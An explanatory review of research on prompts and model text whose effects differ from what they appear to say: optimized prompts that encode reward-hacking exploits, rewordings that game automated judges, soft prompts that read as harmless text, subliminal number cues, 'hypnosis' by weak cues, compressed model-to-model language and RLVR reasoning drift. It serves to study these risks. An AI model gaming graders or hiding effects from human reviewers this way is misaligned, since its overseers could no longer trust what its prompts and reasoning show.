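The choice of tasks somewhat favored the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll picked exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, so the trained models did not have to write them down, but a prompt has to convey the exploit to the model that will use it. They point out that cheating on programming tasks usually takes planning and is easier to find in a model's reasoning, so the advantage of prompts could be smaller there.

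The researchers then had a language model delete only the description of the exploit from the prompt. The model that used the edited prompt generally cheated less and scored lower on the flawed reward, but did better on the real task. The description was therefore causing at least some of the cheating, and the rest of the prompt included useful instructions.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives another example of a readable shortcut. Some of GEPA's prompts contained rules for predicting the right decision from visible features of the task, so the models could succeed without using the channel the researchers had provided for requesting information.

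### What the prompts leave out

Deleting the main description did not always stop the cheating, because in a few cases the editing model left other lines that encouraged it. One line described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the script's answer more often when the hint in a multiple-choice question was a fake grading script. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID", which tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Leftover examples of cheating could have a similar effect.

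Biddulph and Carroll report that the model still cheated less than with the full prompt. They think a careful person could probably spot such lines, which seems plausible for someone who already knows the exploit. But the editing model missed these lines even though it was looking for exploits, so a reviewer could easily miss them too.

An optimized prompt can also leave out anything the model already does by default. In an early version of the word game, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimization, so the prompt didn't necessarily have to include that instruction. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by asking for criticism more forcefully in the task itself. Because an optimized prompt mainly shows changes from the model's default behavior, a prompt with no exploit in it is weak evidence that the model isn't cheating.

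The method is also limited because, in two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, in which case reading the prompt would never reveal them. GEPA's search may also have missed some strategies that a prompt could express. When Biddulph and Carroll showed GEPA sample answers from a trained model, it closed part of the gap, even when they left out that model's reasoning. On the six benchmarks of Agrawal and colleagues, however, GEPA gave Qwen3-8B a higher average score than reinforcement learning did, 54.9% against 48.9%.

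### Prompts that grow long or game the score

A prompt can become too long and repetitive to review easily, even when every sentence is readable. Singhal and colleagues measured this for several optimizers, including their own, PrefPO. PrefPO gives a language model the outputs of two prompts and asks which are better and why. Another call to a language model then uses the criticism to rewrite the losing prompt.

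They compared it with TextGrad, which also revises prompts using written criticism, on 148 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. They also tried a version of PrefPO with an instruction to make minimal changes. GPT-4.1 judged whether each final prompt gamed the conditions:

| Optimizer | Length compared with the original | Prompts judged to game the conditions | Requests passed in all 20 attempts |
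|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 2.2 times | 31% | 75.7% |

In one case, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". In others, it banned words that the original request allowed. These changes make the answer more likely to pass but restrict it in ways the original request did not. Some are arguably sensible, since a person might also aim for 65 sentences to be safe.

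GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the unoptimized requests, so the difference between the optimizers is more reliable than the rates. The instruction to make minimal changes seems to have reduced performance somewhat, though the confidence intervals overlap.

On other tasks, 34% of the text in prompts from the optimizer MIPROv2 was repetitive. MIPROv2 adds worked examples, which repeat the same format. Optimization doesn't always make prompts this long. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts from the optimizer GEPA were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's and scored higher.

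A prompt's wording can also game the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that identified defects and explained them, with an automated judge assessing the explanations. One change to the prompt adopted wording that the judge scored more highly, which raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% but didn't change the system's precision at identifying defects. A reviewer could easily have mistaken the edit for a harmless change of style.

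### What keeps the output readable

The score itself does little to keep prompts readable. As Batorski and colleagues found, gibberish prompts can score as well as fluent ones.

The search leaves the model that proposes the prompts unchanged, so the prompts are written in that model's usual prose. Written feedback probably helps keep them readable, since a natural response to an error message is an instruction that addresses the error. The searches are also short, which gives odd wording fewer chances to accumulate. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with Qwen3-8B for about 1,800 to 7,100 trials per benchmark, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning.

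Editing prompts token by token, as GCG does, would remove this protection, and training the proposing model on the score could too. RLPrompt trains a layer added to a language model this way, and the resulting prompts are often gibberish, although a five-token prompt leaves little room for grammar anyway.

Biddulph and Carroll don't expect GEPA to write illegible prompts unless someone specifically trains the proposing model to do so. But they also suggest using reinforcement learning to make that model a better optimizer. If the reward were only the task score, the prompts could become less readable without anyone intending it, since reinforcement learning can shift a model's writing away from ordinary language. Singhal and colleagues propose a reward that also includes measures of prompt quality, such as length and repetition. That would discourage long or repetitive prompts, but a short,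 non-repetitive prompt can still be gibberish, so the reward would also need a good measure of whether people understand the text.

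## Readable text that acts apart from its meaning

Readable text can also give a false impression of what a prompt does. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example using soft prompts, which consist of free vectors instead of tokens. One soft prompt made GPT-2 sort news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy. When the researchers replaced each of its vectors with the nearest token, the result was an instruction to "write down the conclusion you can reach" by combining two facts.

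### Soft prompts that spell something else

Khashabi and colleagues proposed that this is possible for any text. According to their hypothesis, for every task, model and prompt length there is a small gap Δ such that, whatever text of that length someone picks, there is a soft prompt that

- performs the task with a loss within Δ of the best soft prompt's, and
- turns into the chosen text when each vector is replaced by the nearest token.

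The text can describe a different task or even contradict the one that the soft prompt performs. To find such prompts, the researchers minimized

task loss(p) + γ · distance(p, text),

where the distance is the squared distance between the soft prompt's vectors and the text's token vectors, divided by the number of tokens. With γ at zero, this is ordinary soft-prompt training. A larger γ keeps the vectors closer to the text but makes the prompt worse at its task. They started each search at the text's own vectors and mostly set γ to 0.01.

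They used 62 texts, made up of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random passages, one of which was a line of computer code. With a version of GPT-2 that has 774 million parameters, the average results were:

| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, tied to a text | Relative loss | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94% |
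| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97% |
| Opinion or fact | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 96% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86% |

Tying the soft prompts to correct descriptions of the tasks worked no better, with an average loss of 1.6% compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts.

This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest token. In the earlier example of a vocabulary with the values 1, 2.5 and 6, every number between 1.75 and 4.25 is closest to 2.5, so the best soft prompt, 3, reads as 2.5. In a real model, each token has a region like this in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and that region can contain vectors with very different effects. The method worked less well with four-token prompts, where the match with the text fell below 60%, and better in larger versions of GPT-2. On film reviews with two ratings, the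 relative loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest version to 0.2% in the largest.

In these experiments, the model receives only the vectors, never the readable text. The result is therefore a reason to distrust one way of interpreting soft prompts, but it doesn't show that an ordinary sentence can have a hidden effect. Khashabi and colleagues are right that this method could mislead people. They imagine a company selling a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and discriminates against a minority, while showing customers the prompt's harmless nearest-token text.

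### Format and the order of examples

Small changes to ordinary text can have large effects, even though ordinary text can't hide anything between tokens. People often give a model worked examples before a question, and they have to separate the examples somehow. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the separator, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

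The gap for GPT-4o depends heavily on the question mark. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its score with the question mark was more than four standard deviations below average. Most of the other separators must have mattered much less.

Low scores can also come from the way the grading program reads the answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers 140,000 answers from four models that received the same questions in five formats. Sensitivity to format varied sharply between the models, and the differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the program could find an answer in the reply. The program may therefore mark a correct answer wrong. Consistent with this, Su and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points simply by telling the model which separator to expect.

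The order of the examples matters too. Su and colleagues cite earlier research in which reordering the same examples changed accuracy greatly, and the best order for one model was often not the best for another. Models that received hundreds of examples were much less sensitive to the order of the examples.

It's less clear whether better models solve the problem. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, but not immune. But Su and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B was no more robust than the 8B version. On a test of common sense, the larger model's scores varied by 40 points and the smaller model's by 29.

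Rewording a prompt can have similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' scores and rankings. Most of this research measures task performance. When a question has no correct answer, an irrelevant cue can also change which answer a model prefers.

### Numbers that change a favorite animal

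*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pick up a preference for owls by training on number sequences written by a model that prefers owls. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, published later that year, Zur, Loftus and colleagues tried to get the same effect with a prompt instead of training, which they call subliminal prompting.

They first told Qwen-2.5-7B that it loved owls and asked for its favorite animal. The most likely answer was "owl", but they also searched the less likely answers for numbers whose probability had risen, and found "087". They then told the model that it loved the number 087. "Owl", which previously had a probability of 1%, became one of the five most likely answers. Telling the model that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals.

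Zur and colleagues explain this with token entanglement. A model calculates the score of each token t as

score(t) = uₜ · h,

where h is the model's last vector and uₜ is a fixed output vector for that token. Suppose that "owl" has the output vector (1, 0) and "087" has (0.2, 0.5). A prompt that adds (5, 0) to h raises the score of "owl" by 5, but it also raises the score of "087" by 1. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the vectors have only a few thousand numbers, so the output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Some unrelated tokens will therefore rise and fall together.

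Readers of the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* raised two good objections. One pointed out that Zur and colleagues had not measured whether the vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap. Another noted that random directions in a space this large are almost at right angles, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't force any large overlap. The account also explains why owls make 087 more likely better than it explains why 087 makes owls more likely, since a number in the prompt has to pass through every layer of the model before it can affect the answer.

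Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, compared two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions and one that only continues text. The two versions have almost identical output vectors. For 18 of 20 animals, the phrase "you love" followed by a number could raise the animal's probability in the instruction-following version, but it worked for only one animal in the other version. So overlapping vectors can't be enough to produce the effect. The simplest explanation is that the version that only continues text doesn't treat "you love" as an instruction.

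The counts probably overstate how often the number itself matters. Chauhan and Shah used the most effective number for each animal. They also compared it with an empty prompt, so some of the increase could come from the words "you love". A more conservative measure gave an increase for 41 of 56 animals. Chauhan and Shah suggest repeating the test with a neutral sentence about the number.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, September 2026) tested the entanglement account more directly on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. If the account were complete, numbers whose output vectors resemble an animal's should be the ones that raise that animal's probability. The average correlation between vector similarity and the increase in probability was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one. Even the higher figure corresponds to less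 than 4% of the variation between numbers.

Velmurugan also tested where in the model the number takes effect. The test involved running two prompts with different numbers, copying the vector at the answer position from one run into the other partway through the layers, and checking which number the final animal scores followed. A result of 0 means the copied vector made no difference, and a result near 1 means the scores followed it. Copying the vector halfway through the layers gave a result of 0.04 in the 8B model and 0.77 in the 70B model. So in the larger model, much of the number's influence reaches the answer position long before the model uses its output vectors. The experiment doesn't identify the computation that puts it there.

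The Llama models have a single token for each number of up to three digits, but the Qwen3 models split numbers into digits. In the Llama models, numbers that became more likely after an animal prompt also tended to make that animal more likely, though the correlation was only about 0.1. Velmurugan looked for the same pattern in two small Qwen3 models, using the probability of all the digits in order, and found correlations of about −0.05. Averaging the score per digit and mixing numbers of different lengths gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.23, but these disappeared after an adjustment for length, so they came from differences between short and long numbers. The Qwen3 models were also much smaller than the Llama models, so digit splitting may not be why the pattern was missing.

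*Was it owl a dream*, a small study of Llama-3.2-1B, suggests that some of the supposedly entangled numbers are just the high end of random variation. An animal prompt raised the animal's score steadily through the layers, but the scores of the selected numbers barely changed. The author calls the result inconclusive. Random variation may well explain many weak pairs, but it doesn't explain how a number in the prompt could raise "cat" from 1% to 90%.

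These findings concern prompting, and the training effect may have a different cause. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* attributes it to a few tokens on which differently biased models would disagree, and finds that the effect does not require entanglement across the whole vocabulary. But *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that entanglement predicted which answer letters a model was most likely to start favoring after such training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared in open models when they trained all of the weights rather than a small set of added ones.

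### Model hypnosis

Few single words affect a model as strongly as the number 23 affected Qwen, but *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) showed that many weak cues can together control an answer. A cue here is one choice of content or wording that neither instructs the model nor gives evidence about the question.

They built prompts from templates. A template is a fixed text with slots, each of which has a list of possible fillings. In one template, the slots are the 20 sentences of a story about a woman walking through a forest, and each sentence has ten versions. "The morning air was cool and crisp" can become "The morning's air felt cool and brisk". There were four families of cues:

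| Cue family | What varies | Slots | Options per slot | Possible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | The animals in a list | 10 | 200 | 8 × 10²² |
| Paraphrases | The wording of each sentence in the story | 20 | 10 | 10²⁰ |
| Typos | The errors in each sentence of the story | 20 | 6 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Metadata | The values in a block of technical data | 12 | 6 | 2 × 10⁹ |

One of three questions followed the cues, each with two permitted answers. The model had to say whether it preferred the number 5 or 7, whether causing one harm to prevent five greater harms is right, or whether it was conscious. The four families and three questions make 12 settings, which Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested on 16 open models that answered without reasoning first.

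For each model and setting, they generated 12,000 random prompts and recorded the log-odds of the two answers. They then fitted the formula

ℓ̂(s) = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L),

where s₁ is the filling of the first slot, L is the number of slots and β₁(s₁) is the score of that filling in that slot. The formula assumes that each cue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the other cues are. This makes the problem manageable. The story has 10²⁰ possible versions, but the formula needs only 200 cue scores.

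Suppose a model answers "yes" 6% of the time, which is a log-odds of −2.75. A cue that adds 0.6 raises the log-odds to −2.15, or about 10%. Few people would notice a difference that small. But ten such cues raise the log-odds by 6, to 3.25, and the model then answers "yes" about 96% of the time.

### How well the formula works

Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested the formula on random prompts they had not used to fit it. R², the share of the variation between prompts that the formula explained, had a median of about 0.75 and ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.99. The fit was generally worse for typos and better for metadata.

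The missing variation comes partly from interactions, in which the effect of one cue depends on another. Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured these in lists of ten animals, testing all 1,024 combinations of two options per slot. In Qwen2.5-7B, the animals' separate effects explained 87.3% of the variation on average, and adding interactions between pairs raised this to 96.8%. Interactions among three or more animals therefore hardly mattered, at least in short lists of animals.

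A formula that fits random prompts might fail on extreme ones, where all the cues point the same way. To test this, the researchers ranked the possible prompts by the formula, ran the model on the top 100 and the bottom 100, and kept the two with the highest and lowest measured log-odds. The predictions often held far outside the range of the random prompts. On average, the log-odds of the two selected prompts differed by about ten times the standard deviation of the random ones.

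A range this wide is roughly what we would expect if the effects add up. With 20 slots and two options per slot that differ by 0.6 in log-odds, most of the effects cancel out in a random prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts is 0.3 · √20, or about 1.3. Choosing the higher option in every slot instead of the lower one changes the log-odds by 12, about nine times as much. The important finding is therefore that the effects add up, because the wide range follows from that.

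In the most striking example, the cues were different wordings of a six-sentence version of the story, and the question was the one about causing harm. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with a probability of 6% for the original wording and 99.93% for a rewording that begins "The air was refreshing and cool in the morning" and ends "She picked up her path once more." Another rewording lowered the probability to 0.000024%.

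"Weak" is relative here. The change from 6% to 99.93% is about 10 in log-odds, or 1.7 per sentence. If the sentences contributed equally, changing just one would have raised the probability from 6% to about 25%. That is much less than the whole story's effect, but someone comparing the two prompts would probably notice the increase.

The 20-sentence story and the animal lists rely less on any one cue. If gᵢ is the contribution of slot i to the distance between the two selected prompts, the effective number of slots is

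(Σ gᵢ)² / Σ gᵢ².

For example, contributions of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 36/12, or 3. The value was 16.9 out of a possible 20 for typos and the harm question in Qwen3-8B. It was only 4.0 out of 12 for metadata and the choice between 5 and 7 in Qwen3-14B, because one field had a large effect. That field gave the request's priority, and the prompt that made the model choose 5 contained "priority": 5, so a reader might well guess which way it would push the answer.

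Rewording the text around the cues didn't remove their effect. Boix-Adsera and Tessler had Claude write 15 versions of the sentence that introduced the list of animals, then tested 1,000 lists with each version on two models. Each new wording shifted the log-odds by a similar amount for every list, and the animals' effects stayed about the same.

### Reasoning models and transfer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can't read the probability of the final answer directly. Boix-Adsera and Tessler instead asked each random prompt once and fitted the formula to the answers. They then tested each selected prompt with 100 new answers, so a lucky result during the search could not inflate the reported figures:

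| Model | Cues | Answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | Conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | Prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Typos | Right to cause one harm | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Themes of an essay collection | Disagrees with causing one harm | 8% | 76% |

For Claude Sonnet 5, the list that led to "yes" included a chimpanzee, a dolphin and a trout, while the list that led to "no" included a ladybug, a rhinoceros and an alpaca. Finding these two lists took only 2,500 random prompts. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably protect even recent commercial models from irrelevant cues.

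These results are not a fair sample of how reasoning models behave. Boix-Adsera and Tessler first estimated how often each commercial model gave each answer in different settings, then chose three in which the model was undecided. This saved money, because testing a model that nearly always gives the same answer takes many more samples. But the first three rows of the table therefore come from settings that favored the method. The fourth row uses different cues and a differently worded question from the rest of the study.

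Prompts selected for one model often affected others. Among the 16 models without reasoning, the same one of the two selected prompts made an answer more likely in both models of most pairs, especially when the two came from the same family. This agreement was clearly better than chance for animals and for some of the paraphrase and metadata settings. The test only measures whether the effect has the same direction, so a prompt that completely reverses one model's answer may barely change another's.

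### What the experiments leave open

Each question forces a choice between two answers, with no agreed answer that the model could work out. When a model has no reason to prefer 5 or 7, an irrelevant list of animals may be enough to determine its choice. This matters less for questions that a model reliably answers correctly. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 99.9999%, its log-odds are 13.8. Lowering them by 10, the size of the shift in Qwen3-8B's story, would still leave it right about 98% of the time.

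Some useful questions are harder, however. Batorski and colleagues' prompts, for example, changed accuracy on hard science questions that have right answers. Many practical decisions are also close calls, such as whether a borderline message breaks a rule. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested neither decisions like these nor free-form answers, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment on both.

They also don't explain why the effects add up. The log-odds would be additive if each cue contributed separately to the model's last vector, because the last step only multiplies and adds. But the cues first pass through many layers that can combine them in complicated ways, and it is not obvious why their effects on the answer stay so close to additive.

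### Real associations or accidents of the model?

Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that the cues may work like the image patterns of Ilyas and colleagues, which people overlook although they help to predict the correct label. Each cue might have a weak but real association with one of the answers, and models that learn from similar text would learn similar associations. The effects could instead be accidents of a particular model's training. Boix-Adsera and Tessler say that deciding between these explanations will take further research.

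Some of the animal lists look like real associations. In Qwen2.5-32B, the list that made the model approve of causing one harm included a wasp, a rat, a viper, a locust and a vulture. The list that made it disapprove included a penguin, a red panda and a humpback whale. Unpleasant animals could be expected to make harm seem more acceptable, and someone who saw both lists with the question might guess which was which. In Phi-4, the list that led to claims of consciousness contained a chimpanzee, an orca and a dolphin, and the opposite list contained a cobra, a hornet and a locust.

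Other cues have no apparent link to their effects, such as a shark, a cardinal and an emu making Gemini 3 Flash prefer 5, or "trese" instead of "trees" affecting a moral judgment. The transfer results fit this division fairly well. Animals, which have the most meaning, transferred best, while typos, which have the least, did not transfer clearly better than chance. But models also split misspelled words into tokens differently, so a typo may not be the same cue for two models.

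Transfer does not prove a genuine association either, because models from the same family share much of their training and could share the same accidents. A better test would be to measure the associations in ordinary text, or by asking people, and check whether they predict the cue scores. People could also look at pairs of selected prompts and guess which answer each one favors. If they did well, the effect would be partly predictable from the text.

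An association can be real and still not occur to most people reading a prompt. Commenters on *It's Owl in the Numbers* reported that some chat models connect the number 121 with owls, although the effect was weak when they last tried it. They traced the link to an 1827 book of American birds, in which plate 121 shows a snowy owl. A comment on *Was it owl a dream* proposes that 087 is the closest that digits come to spelling "OWL". If these explanations are right, the models learned the associations from human writing.

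## Text that models write for models: compression and language drift

Researchers usually find unreadable text by searching for it, but a language model can also write text that people struggle to read. A model can do this when asked to write for another model instead of a person. It can also do it without being asked, when developers train it only on whether its answers are correct.

### Asking a model to write for another model

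Long prompts cost money, and ordinary prose contains many words that help people follow it but add little information. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models shorten texts without regard for human readers. They told the models to write for "another equally intelligent LLM" in as few tokens as possible. The models could mix languages, choosing the most informative words, and replace phrases with emoji or mathematical symbols. They had to keep every detail and produce text that any other model could understand without a key. The researchers call this kind of text BabelTele.

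One of their examples is a Chinese court judgment about an apartment buyer whose title documents were late. The compressed version uses π for the buyer, Δ for the defendants and K for the contract, much as American law students do in their notes, and gives the verdict in Chinese. One line contains the compensation calculation, "Base 368636*4.75%BankRate). Cap 3y pre-suit=>52531". The arithmetic is right, since three years of interest at 4.75% on a price of 368,636 comes to 52,531. A lawyer who knows Chinese could probably follow most of the text, so it is a borderline case of an unreadable string.

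The compressed texts are also improbable, but much less so than strings found by gradient search. Under Llama-3-8B, the original texts averaged a perplexity of 9.6, readable summaries 11.3 and the compressed versions 177. Across the eight models that Zhu and colleagues tried, the compressed versions scored between 109 and 301. The strings found by search in Hu and colleagues' comparison probably scored around 120,000.

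Shortening a text without losing information necessarily raises its perplexity. A text of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 10 is as improbable as one of 500 tokens with a perplexity of 100. The high scores therefore partly reflect successful compression.

To test readability directly, Zhu and colleagues paid university students to answer multiple-choice questions about ten long passages. The students answered fewer questions correctly with the compressed texts than with the originals, and found the compressed texts harder, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. The comparison favors the model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the compressed texts and the students had presumably never seen the notation. Gemini may also have remembered some of the answers, since the questions come from QuALITY, a public dataset from 2022. Zhu and colleagues could have checked this by asking it the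 same questions without the passages.

### Can other models read it?

The study's best-known figure is that compressed text kept 99.5% of its "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of its original length. Fidelity here means accuracy on questions about the text, relative to accuracy with the original. The 99.5% figure matches the best results in a test of transfer between models, where Claude answered 94.4% of the questions correctly from compressed texts and 94.9% from the originals, a difference of one question out of 214.

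Other pairs of models did much worse:

| Model answering | From the original | From its own compression | From GPT's compression | From Kimi's compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek | 94.4% | 78.5% | 90.2% | 69.6% |
| Gemini | 97.2% | 88.3% | 93.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT | 94.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 70.6% |
| Kimi | 93.0% | 68.7% | 89.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen | 94.4% | 74.3% | 92.5% | 70.1% |

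Models had no clear advantage with their own compressions. Kimi, for example, did worse with Kimi's compressions than any other model did. This is good evidence that the compressions are not a private code and that their quality depends mostly on which model wrote them.

GPT's compressions may have worked well partly because they were longer. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text, while Gemini removed more than 95% and the other models between 80% and 90%. But Gemini's compressions worked better than Kimi's, so the degree of compression can't be the whole explanation. When Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini's compressions to five Qwen models of different sizes, accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points, with no steady improvement as the models got larger.

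Compressed text can also require more reasoning. DeepSeek averaged 473 tokens of reasoning per question with the original texts, 773 with GPT's compressions and 2,493 with Kimi's. Zhu and colleagues found similar increases with heavily shortened summaries, so the extra reasoning may come from missing information more than from the odd notation.

A person who can't read a compressed text can ask a model to explain it, which makes it easier to review than a jailbreak suffix with no message to recover. If the compression lost a detail, the model might fill the gap with a plausible guess. A reviewer who has the original can check for such guesses, but hidden effects are harder to check for. Zhu and colleagues mainly tested whether the content survives, and they warn that compression could change how a text affects a model in unexpected ways.

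### What giving up readability gains

Developers have a reason to use compressed text if it works better than readable text of the same length. Zhu and colleagues compared the two on 4,714 questions and found that compressed text worked better, especially for transcripts of city council meetings. As the texts got shorter, accuracy fell less sharply with the compressed text than with ordinary summaries or the output of LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes the less informative tokens. The team used 13 versions of the instruction, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording. One version asked for the shortest possible text with no loss of information and no concern for human readers.

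But all of these instructions also require the model to keep every detail, which a request for a summary normally doesn't. That requirement alone could explain some of the advantage. A fairer comparison would include readable notes written under the same requirement.

Zhu and colleagues also compressed the messages between two agents that did research together. When both agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, compression saved 39% of the tokens, and the system kept 96.6% of its original score. With one Gemini agent and one GPT-5.4 agent, compression saved 44% of the tokens, and the system kept 99.7% of its score.

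Their test of agent memory used LoCoMo, a benchmark with ten long conversations that are each divided into dozens of sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro compressed each session separately. For each question, the system retrieved the four sessions that seemed most relevant, and Gemini answered from those:

| Stored text | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,820 | 64.8% |
| Readable summary | 1,366 | 61.1% |
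| BabelTele | 1,382 | 62.5% |

Compression halved the number of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Readable summaries of almost the same length lowered it by 3.8 points, so giving up readability improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points. Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error, and a difference this small could be chance. For short conversations like these, about 700 tokens per session, a developer could save nearly as many tokens with notes that people can read.

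### Training that rewards only the answer

Training can change how a model writes even when nobody asks for compression. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the simplest form of RLVR, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can write anything in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering.

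Researchers had already seen small networks develop their own codes, or shift the meanings of words, when the reward was for communicating successfully. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked whether rewarding correct answers could have a similar effect on the reasoning of language models. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(H(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

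where H is the distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute H, but the definition makes it possible to prove things about drift.

Because of the order of the two distributions, this version of the KL divergence is large when the model almost never writes something that people often write, but it depends little on what the model writes instead. Suppose people use one phrase 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A model that uses the second phrase only once in a million times has a drift of 1.06, although everything it writes is normal English. A model that copies people half of the time and writes gibberish the other half has a drift of only 0.69. So the definition measures distance from human writing, not how hard the text is to read.

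### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as any series of models whose expected reward R never falls, where R is the average probability of the correct answer. They compare it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example reasoning and answers. They treat a fine-tuning run as any series of models for which the examples never become less likely on average. They then prove three results:

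- **RLVR allows unlimited drift.** For any starting model, sup LD(πₙ) = ∞ over all possible RLVR runs.
- **Fine-tuning limits drift.** For any starting model and set of examples, there is a finite γ such that LD(πₙ) ≤ γ in every run.
- **A limit on drift also limits reward.** For every limit ε there is a looser limit δ > ε such that max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε.

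The proof for RLVR uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit. This shows that the reward permits drift, but does not show that training would cause it. Sullivan and Koller point out that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, which is a reason to expect little drift.

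Fine-tuning limits drift because the examples include the reasoning, so a model that drifts far enough must get worse at predicting them. But γ can be enormous. A model fine-tuned on gibberish examples would write gibberish and still be within its limit.

The theorem about reward is the most worrying because it seems to mean that developers must choose between readable reasoning and performance. It holds because the model with the highest possible reward gives all its probability to one answer per question. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite. Any model with finite drift can therefore gain reward by moving a little closer to the highest-reward model.

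But this movement can happen in the answers alone. The two phrases in the example could instead be a right answer and a wrong one. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time and a model gives it one time in a million, the model has a drift of 1.06 because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its reasoning is exactly what a person would write.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but argue that it still counts as language drift. If people usually fail at a task, their typical reasoning leads to wrong answers. A model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words with a different meaning. That is true in such a case, but the model could also write correct reasoning in plain English. This would also count as drift, because people rarely write correct reasoning for that task, yet it would be easier to follow than the human version.

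The theorem also doesn't establish how much a given limit reduces reward. Sullivan and Koller say that a small amount of drift is probably enough for some tasks, but they still conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep improving the best models with RLVR. The theorem supports this conclusion only for drift as they define it, not for loss of readability.

### What happened in small models

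Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems to see how much drift occurs in practice. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times by fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Because they couldn't measure drift directly, they measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the final answer without seeing the problem. The table gives the area between the resulting curves for RLVR and fine-tuning, which is negative if RLVR made the reasoning harder to follow:

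| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The differences were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of each model with about the same accuracy. They attribute the exception, Qwen, to what it could already do. Before training, it often gave the right answer and then continued with another question, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. They conclude that drift is a side effect of learning new behavior. The results fit that conclusion, but only three models were compared, two that drifted and one that didn't, and they differ in many other ways.

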